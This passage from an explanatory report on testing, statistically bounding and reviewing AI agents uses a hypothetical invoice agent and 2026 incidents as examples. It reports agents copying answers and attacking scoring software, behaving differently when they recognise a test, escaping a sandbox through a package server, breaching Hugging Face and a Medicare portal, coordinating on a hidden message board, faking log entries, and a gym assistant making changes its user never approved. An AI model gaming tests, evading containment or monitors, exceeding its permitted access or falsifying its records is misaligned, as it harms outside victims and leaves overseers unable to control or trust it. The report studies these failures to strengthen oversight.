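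These rates come from exercises in which the agent's job is to break into things, so they may not apply to office work. Still, a few such runs can change a result considerably. Suppose the company tests its agent on 100 disputed invoices and someone has left the answer sheet in a folder the agent can read. The agent solves 60 properly, copies 20 answers and gets 20 wrong.

| Treatment of the copied answers | Score |
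|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 80% |
| Count them as failures | 60% |
| Leave those invoices out | 75% |

The first score is too high for any purpose. The second may understate ability, since the agent might have solved some of the 20 cases without the answer sheet, but it is the right score for a company that wants to know how often the agent follows the rules. Using the third means assuming that the copied cases were no harder than the rest. A tester should publish all three, or at least say which treatment produced the headline figure. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own.

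Asking an agent whether it cheated doesn't work well. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI uses a language model to search the full record of each run for cheating, and people review the records before it publishes capability results. AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as minimums because the search may miss cases.

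Removing the opportunity beforehand is easier. The invoice company should keep the answers and scoring software on a machine the agent can't reach, and have a person complete each task first to confirm that it is possible. In one AISI case, a misconfigured test had no solution. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure.

### Agents that recognise a test

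Test results are hard to apply to live use if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out one operator's identity, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Recognising a test can distort an agent's results in either direction. The agent might follow the rules more carefully because it expects to be graded, or break them because it thinks nobody can be hurt. In AISI's test, Astra sometimes said it attacked because nobody could be hurt, and Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of its high attack rate.

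They doubt that it explains everything. Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and in one run it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Its remarks about the simulation may have been an excuse rather than a cause, and an agent can recognise a test without writing it down. Researchers therefore can't get a reliable corrected rate simply by removing the runs that contain such remarks.

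More realistic tests should reduce the problem. AISI used a model to simulate the agent's environment, gave that model tools for calculations it had been getting wrong, and had it rewrite a response when the agent spotted a mistake. The invoice company has an easier option. It can send a copy of each day's real emails, which contain nothing to reveal the test, to a second agent whose payment tool records payments without making them.

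Such a shadow run has its own gaps. The second agent's queries never reach suppliers, so testers can't see how it would handle their replies. The agent may also notice that the bank never confirms its payments. A month of real email might contain no fraud, so the company would still need a red team.

### Tests that differ from live use

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had to take over a simulated company network. Both succeeded in every completed run. Several conditions made this easier than an attack on a similar real network would be:

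- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well with the simulation software.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Other conditions may have made the models look less capable than they are. AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve their results. The test is still strong evidence that these models can carry out long attacks by themselves. But it doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed against a company with a competent security team, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading it that way.

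Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off, because otherwise they can't see what the model would try. The invoice company should test with its safeguards both off and on. Suppose the agent attempts 30 wrong payments in 100 attacks with them off, and only one goes through with them on. The company then knows that its safety depends heavily on the payment software, and that an outage there would be serious. If it had run only the second test, it might have wrongly attributed the low number of wrong payments to the model.

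Running two sets of tests costs more, and the company can't reproduce every live condition in either set. It can at least list the known differences between test and live conditions beside the result, and note whether each one probably made the agent look safer or more dangerous. For some differences, such as turning off a model's thinking, it may be unclear which until someone tests both settings.

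### What a pass supports

Suppose a red team spends two weeks trying to make the invoice agent reveal another supplier's prices, and fails. The company may be tempted to record that the agent "protects confidential data". The result supports a narrower claim:

> With its current model, instructions, tools and permissions, the invoice agent did not disclose any other supplier's prices in response to 2,000 emails from four testers. The testers could read its replies but not its instructions.

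This claim covers only the configuration tested. If the company changes the model or gives the agent a new search tool, it has a different system to test. The testers used only email, so the claim doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the supplier register. The four testers also may not represent all possible attackers. A former employee who knows the agent's instructions, or someone with a larger computing budget, might succeed on the first day. Working out how low a leak rate 2,000 clean results can support requires statistical analysis.

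The claim also leaves out why the agent passed. AISI examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up that gave simulated hacking exercises to models from several developers. When models did not complete an attack on an outsider, some explained that it would be harmful or outside their scope, and others cited practical obstacles. AISI cautions that these explanations are often hard to interpret. But the difference matters because a model that stopped only at an obstacle might continue once someone removes it.

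The red team should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. If the agent refused to discuss another supplier, the test gives some evidence that it will refuse again. If it searched for the prices and the database timed out, the red team should count that run as a failure and repeat the test with the database working.

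## How many tests are enough?

A red team sends the invoice agent 2,000 hostile emails, and the agent discloses no prices. It might still disclose them later, because an agent that leaks once in every 5,000 emails would pass the same test about two times in three. A clean result can only set an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends mostly on the number of tests.

### What a clean result rules out

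Suppose every test has the same probability *p* of failing and no test affects another. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 1-in-20 event:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

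> *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, more than 95% of such test series would contain at least one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

If the invoice agent handles 3,000 test invoices without a wrongful payment, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 1,000 invoices a day, that still allows about one wrongful payment daily. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show it. The company can also work backwards from the number of wrongful payments it is willing to risk:

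| Most wrongful payments the company will accept | Failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| One a week | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| One a month | 0.005% | 63,000 |
| One a year | 0.0004% | 750,000 |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The company would then need about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure, to support the 0.1% claim.

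All these figures assume independent tests with a constant probability of failure, the conditions that O'Reilly's *Case Summary* attaches to the rule. Testers can easily write tests that aren't independent. If they make 3,000 invoices by changing the names and dates on 30 templates, and the agent treats every copy of a template alike, they have in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

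### Samples of approvals

The same formula applies when an auditor samples a control's records. Suppose she picks 25 of last quarter's payments above £5,000 and finds that each was properly approved. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 11%, so as many as one in nine of the quarter's large payments could have gone out without approval. If she checks 60 payments and all were approved, the bound falls to about 5%.

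Here independence means the auditor draws payments at random from the whole quarter. If she takes all 25 from one week, she learns little about the other twelve weeks. Even a random sample can miss failures that cluster. Suppose the approval queue was down for two of the quarter's 63 working days and every large payment on those days went through unreviewed. If large payments are spread evenly over the quarter, a random sample of 25 has a 45% chance of missing the outage, and a sample of 60 has a 14% chance.

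For this control, the auditor could avoid sampling by having software compare every large payment with the approval log. She would still need a sample to judge whether the clerk had looked at the invoices, because the log doesn't show that.

### Success over many runs

An agent that usually succeeds on a single run can still be unlikely to succeed on several in a row. If it handles each invoice correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 43% chance of getting eight in a row right (0.9⁸).

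That result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all the agent's errors instead fell on one kind of invoice, which a tenth of suppliers always send and the rest never send, the agent would get eight in a row right for 90% of suppliers.

Repetition helps an attacker. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 emails works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A fraudster who sends one each working day would reach that probability in about five months. If the agent always responds to the same email in the same way, the attempts aren't independent, and resending a failed email achieves nothing.

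All 2,000 of the red team's attack emails failed, which puts an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate per email. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. To get that chance below 5%, the red team would need nearly 6,000 tests with no successful attack.

### The limit on proving very high reliability

Aviation engineers found the limits of this method decades ago, because they want critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Assuming a constant failure rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait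 an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as engineers removed the first few bugs. They extended the trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

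*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion about programs that have run for some time without failing. If such a program's failure rate is constant and an observer had no earlier opinion about it, she should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, she must first observe a billion such hours. Similarly, if the invoice agent completes 3,000 tests without failing, the odds are even that it will handle the next 3,000 invoices, or three days' worth, without failing.

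An invoice agent doesn't have to be as reliable as a flight control system. The 750,000 clean tests in the table would cost £75,000 at 10p a run, which a large company might be willing to pay. But in a later retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing lets engineers simulate very long tests, so the difficulty is now in establishing whether the test environment and the scoring are trustworthy. If the scoring rule can't recognise an improper handling fee, the company could run a million tests without recording that failure.

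They also reject the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit for all software. The claims that testing can support depend on the system and the available evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

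### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles, assuming every mile carries the same independent risk. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

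Real fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) put the total at just over 220 million. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July.

That total still doesn't meet Kalra and Paddock's test, because the miles included a death. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. Another car then hit the rider, who died. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and any further death would raise it more. Waymo accepts that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant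 result on deaths alone.

Measuring more common outcomes takes far fewer miles. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

These are the company's own calculations, although it publishes the data behind them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million Waymo miles. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police and an 81% lower rate of injury crashes than for human drivers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

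Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets where Waymo operates. They are weaker evidence about other roads or about how the cars compare with better drivers. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers. She adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

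In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, the safety engineer Phil Koopman warns that a good average can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. An invoice agent could have a low overall error rate and still make most of its errors on small foreign suppliers, who can least afford to wait for payment.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

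A bound from testing holds in live use only if the test cases resemble the live ones. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the setting in which it is used, and that engineers have no general way to convert a result from one setting to another. Suppose all 3,000 test invoices are in pounds, but 2% of live invoices are in other currencies and the agent mishandles one in ten of those. It will make two wrongful payments a day, twice the supposed maximum.

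The agent may have no stable failure rate against an attacker. It might resist all but one in ten million possible emails, so random testing would almost never find the exception, but a fraudster who found it could use it every day. The red team's 0.15% bound therefore applies only to its four testers and their methods, and doesn't cover someone who adapts the attacks to the agent, as CAISI and AISI did.

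Changing the system can also invalidate earlier test results. Suppose the agent fails test 2,900 and an engineer rewrites its instructions. The 2,899 earlier passes were for the old version, so the company can't add 100 new passes and claim 2,999. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, so confidence in the repair requires a long run without failures afterward. On the strictest view, every new model, tool or instruction resets the count to zero.

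Waymo combines the mileage from all its software releases because each release alone would have too few miles. The total is good evidence of how the fleet has performed but weaker evidence of how new software will perform, which Waymo assesses separately before release. An invoice company that updates its agent every two weeks would have the same difficulty, and it would need a rule for how much of the evidence from earlier versions still counts after each update.

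### Getting more from a limited number of tests

In stratified sampling, testers divide the cases into kinds and decide how many of each to test. Suppose 95% of the company's invoices are routine, 4% come from suppliers whose details have recently changed, and 1% are in foreign currencies. The company can run 3,000 tests, and the agent passes them all.

| Kind of invoice | Tests in proportion to use | Upper bound | Tests split equally | Upper bound |
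|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2,850 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Changed details | 120 | 2.5% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Foreign currency | 30 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| All invoices | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.3% |

The equal split gives much stronger evidence about rare invoices but a weaker overall bound. It is the better choice if an error on a rare invoice costs much more than one on a routine invoice. Each bound still depends on the tests being independent and the test cases representing the kind of invoice it covers. Waymo uses a related method when it adjusts the human crash rate to match where its cars drive most in each city.

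Testers should be careful about adding such bounds together. In the proportional sample, weighting each kind's bound by its share of invoices and adding the results gives a bound of 0.3%, while pooling the same 3,000 tests gives 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism.

Importance sampling applies a similar idea to individual cases. The tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in use, then gives their results less weight to compensate. Suppose one live invoice in 1,000 includes an improper handling fee. She includes 1,000 of these in a set of 2,000 tests, and the agent wrongly pays 50 of them. Fee invoices are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so she divides the overall failure rate of 2.5% by 500 and gets 0.005%, or about one wrongful payment every 20 working days. An ordinary sample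 of 2,000 would contain only about two such invoices and would probably show no failures.

The method works only if the tester knows which cases are dangerous and how often they occur. She may know this from past invoices in the case of handling fees, but she would have to guess the weight for fraud that nobody has tried yet.

Relevant prior evidence can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the agent's previous version processed 50,000 invoices without a wrongful payment, and the company judges the versions similar enough to count these as 10,000 tests of the new one. If the new version then passes 3,000 tests without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini's method gives an 81% chance that the next 3,000 invoices will all go well, compared with 50% without the earlier evidence. This result depends heavily on the decision to count 10,000. If the new version uses a different model, the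 right number might be close to zero.

A supplier's reputation is usually weaker evidence than it appears. If a firm's last nine agents all met their reliability targets, and each project independently had the same chance of success, the tenth has a 1-in-11 chance (about 9%) of missing its target under Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

Some statisticians think testers should use such information anyway. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that a deliberately cautious 95% bound can lead to poor decisions when people use it in later calculations. On this view, it is "better to be candid than conservative", and testers should state what they already believe and how uncertain they are.

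The danger is that an expert's confidence takes the place of evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that expert judgement will remain part of dependability claims and look for cautious ways to use it. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the invoice agent's failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. If she is wrong, the agent could in the worst case fail on every invoice. The overall chance of failure on the next invoice could therefore be as high as 5.1% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001). Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that she is wrong.

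## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about reviews and controls?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but it had received several warnings since May that they were getting out. OpenAI later published a technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' records, so reviewers can follow in detail how a control failed and why no one stopped the test after the warnings.

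### The boundary OpenAI relied on

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. Most of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

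The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from a server inside its research network that ran JFrog's Artifactory. That server could make requests to the internet, so the isolation depended on it refusing every request it should not pass on. OpenAI reports that it failed to do so because of previously unknown flaws. The agents also used the server to leave one another messages, at first using only their ordinary access.

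### Two months of warnings

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Some had tasks they couldn't complete. They looked for a way out through the package server and began leaving notes on it | It reports no response at the time |
| 26 May | They reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | They took administrator control of the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
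| 4–5 July | Their traffic knocked the server offline | Responders found the takeover, shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | | It rebuilt the server with tighter limits and restarted the cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | They reached the internet again, through the rebuilt server | It reports no alert |

Detection worked at least partly on 27 June, because the responders knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to get into other parts of the network. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped the importance of the messages when the evaluations restarted. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

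The repair of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that OpenAI had found, but the agents then found another. The messages also came back in a new form. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board was available, and rebuilding a server doesn't change what a model has learned. A rollback of the invoice agent could fail in the same way if the company restored its software but kept a model that had learned unwanted behavior.

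### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset, and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its users' datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained control of machines in several clusters less than 13 hours after the first command.

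Hugging Face cut off the OpenAI models on 13 July. Three days later it disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because other agents then attacked OpenAI itself. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package server. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the link that day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

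The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders did not begin halting the agents' runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring, so the tool was not fully independent of the systems it monitored.

The shutdown also had to reach every copy of the model, which is possible only if someone has listed them all. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

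### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices with about 1,300 agent records and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

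ExploitGym unintentionally contains tasks that nobody can complete as instructed, and agents that received one began looking for ways to cheat. They quickly worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the scoring software would also read their records and fail them if they hadn't used the intended method, a check that OpenAI had never switched on. The agents therefore broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

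OpenAI gives a different emphasis and describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Testers can hide the answers better if agents are looking for them, but need to remove impossible tasks if those tasks drive agents to attack the scoring. OpenAI's own figures support the second explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

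The two accounts also appear to conflict on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring software and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. Both statements could be true if the two groups examined different logs. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious trials, but they accept that subtler ones would be harder to notice. A reviewer who relies on an agent's log should ask whether the agent can access the software that writes it.

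Much of what is known about the attack still comes from OpenAI. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers agree that OpenAI's agents carried it out. Hugging Face had also independently reconstructed more than 17,000 events before it knew whose agents they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and its safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs were outside their remit. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for most of the reading, and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

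### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI has narrowed or removed internet access across its research systems and is adding a second, separate layer of network controls around high-risk work. It is also extending its use of software that scans the models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or escape. It had used this software mainly on internal coding, so it monitored research runs like these less closely.

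The change most relevant to the events of 27 June is that the safety, security and research teams are now expected to pause an activity when a severe alert reaches them, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour of detection, which an unannounced drill could test.

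OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. In other experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products cut agents' tendency to attack test infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, some of which it calls preliminary. Its engineers also knew by then what they were looking for, so a fairer test would use an escape they hadn't already studied.

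### A late warning to Australia

OpenAI reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack and found other incidents. In one, on 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI says its review found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records.

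The agent's task had nothing to do with hacking, so this case is more relevant than the Hugging Face case to most companies that use agents. The invoice agent could behave similarly if it needed a delivery date and found a weak login page on a supplier's website.

The warning took 84 days to reach the Australian government:

- Nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI's security team documented the breach, which it had done by 12 August.
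- Another 29 days passed before OpenAI sent an email, on 10 September, to an address where the public can report security flaws.
- The email then sat unread for about a day and a half, because staff at the agency, Services Australia, checked that inbox once a day.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September without raising it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, drawing on Guardian Australia's reporting. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

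OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the day it found a connection to the attack, but by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. Nobody in Australia knew there was a breach to investigate. A company is under the least outside pressure to report a breach when the victim hasn't noticed it, which is also when the victim most needs to be told.

The Australian government responded in November. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and plans to set up a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not published the full review. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), only asks the government to "consider"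 a mandatory scheme with deadlines, which is weaker than some headlines suggest.

### Cases outside OpenAI's main investigation

Agents have also crossed boundaries in ordinary use. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user had approved neither step. The harm was small, but it can be explained without test conditions or disabled safeguards.

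Other incidents besides the Hugging Face attack also came out of security testing. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, according to OpenAI, incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, were separate from that attack. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards during incidents, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to one model.

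The table below compares the best-documented cases. The takeover of the package server has its own row because OpenAI discovered and repaired it before the attack on Hugging Face began.

| Incident | Assumed control | What failed | Who noticed | Delay to disclosure | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package server, June | Agents could only fetch packages | A flaw gave them administrator control | OpenAI, fully only when the server crashed nine days later | JFrog heard the next day, the public in August | New server and tighter limits, with tests restarted within two days |
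| Hugging Face, July | The sandbox had no route to the internet | The rebuilt server gave agents an indirect route | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | Nine days from the first breach until OpenAI told Hugging Face | Model withdrawn, test blocked, wider monitoring |
| Medicare portal, June | The portal gave the public only published data | A flaw let the agent run instructions on the server | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | 84 days to the agency | Australia plans a regulator and reporting rules |
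| Gym bookings, August report | The gym's limit on advance booking | The system accepted changes that broke the limit | ABC News made it public | Unknown | ASD advised users to have a person approve agents' actions |

### Why the cases give no failure rate

These numbers can't be used to predict what another agent would do. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board attacked Hugging Face, which is 58%, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5% of all agents took part. The agents read one another's messages and persuaded one another to join, so they can't be treated as the independent trials that a statistical bound requires. Many also had impossible tasks, and most ran on an unusually persistent model with safeguards switched off.

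Counting incidents across the industry works no better. Companies can report only the breaches they notice, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that they still decide whether to disclose them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of old runs. A company that never searched would have a cleaner record, so a buyer comparing disclosed incidents would wrongly prefer it. OpenAI and Anthropic have told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents. Such a duty would remove some of this distortion.

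### Which review step could have caught the fault?

These judgements are made with hindsight. OpenAI's staff had to pick out the important alerts from many others without knowing how events would turn out.

The clearest missed chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack came when OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July. It had known by 5 July that agents under test had taken over a server. The evaluations could have stayed paused under a reassessment trigger that stops testing if an agent gains administrator access anywhere, until someone outside the team has verified the isolation again. The runs behind the attack all started on or after 7 July, so a longer halt would at least have delayed it. Whether it would have prevented the attack depends on what the verification covered. The isolation would have passed a check that only tested whether the known flaws still worked, because the agents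 used a new one.

An architecture review that assumed the package server was already compromised could have avoided that problem. Without knowing of any particular flaw, the reviewer could have seen that an attacker on that server could reach the internet. The invoice company's test copy of its systems relies on a similar boundary. If the test copy and the live payment software share a login service or a package server, the reviewer should treat that service as a possible route from one to the other.

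Narrower credentials would probably have helped less. Many research workloads shared one credential for the package server, which made it harder to tell the agents apart, but the agents were soon back after OpenAI removed it in early July. Supplier oversight looks weaker still, since JFrog couldn't have warned its customers about flaws it hadn't found.

Monitoring coverage was the most important control to review in the Medicare breach, which nobody noticed for weeks. The agent had internet access for its research, so testing whether it could escape a sandbox would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer could have asked which kinds of run the monitors covered, then inserted a harmless but forbidden action into a kind of run they didn't cover. The gym assistant should have needed human approval before making a change that affected another customer.

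OpenAI took 29 days to write to Australia, and neither better isolation nor better monitoring would have shortened that delay. Someone needed to be responsible for notifying outsiders by a deadline. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published documents left this responsibility, among others, unassigned. OpenAI now plans to settle who decides when to notify affected outsiders and when to pause an activity.

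Organisations also need to check how they handle the warnings they receive. Services Australia's security centre worked around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff opened once a day. The invoice company can test this by having an outsider send a realistic warning to its published security address on a Friday evening, and recording when it reaches a person who can stop the agent.

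## How independent must the reviewer be, and what must the reviewer see?

OpenAI invited the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and it decided which period they could examine. They still published findings that differ from OpenAI's account. But a company that picks its reviewers and limits what they see can influence even an honest review. A report on the invoice agent is therefore hard to interpret unless it states who appointed and paid the reviewer and what evidence the reviewer had.

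### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

| Reviewer | Incentive | Access | Cost to the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the agent | Wants to launch on time, and any fault is its own mistake | Everything, at once | Staff time |
| Internal audit | Didn't build the agent, but has the same employer | Nearly everything, if managers cooperate | Salaries |
| An outside firm that the company pays | Needs a good reputation, but also wants to be hired again | Whatever the contract allows | Fees, and staff time to answer questions |
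| A firm that an insurer or regulator appoints | Has little reason to please the company | Whatever the policy or the law lets it demand | Fees, perhaps through a premium or levy, and less control over timing |

Self-review and internal audit are useful because insiders know where to look. An internal auditor may remember an old payment script that an outsider would never hear about. But internal reviews offer little reassurance to a supplier or a bank. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for companies that develop the most capable AI models. They consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give credible assurance by itself, and note that commercial pressure can lead safety teams to narrow a review or approve a product early.

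Hiring an outside firm solves only part of this problem. A contract can make the fee independent of the findings, but the firm may still soften its report to win next year's contract. Rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If a small testing firm earns £1 million a year and the invoice company pays it £200,000 of that, the client's 20% share exceeds both thresholds.

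Insurers have a better incentive, since they lose money when an audit misses a serious fault. But an insurer might care only about losses its policy covers, such as fraud, and ignore the suppliers whose valid invoices the agent rejects. Brundage and colleagues also suggest industry levies and funds run by regulators, but find little evidence on which arrangement works best.

### What each kind of access allows

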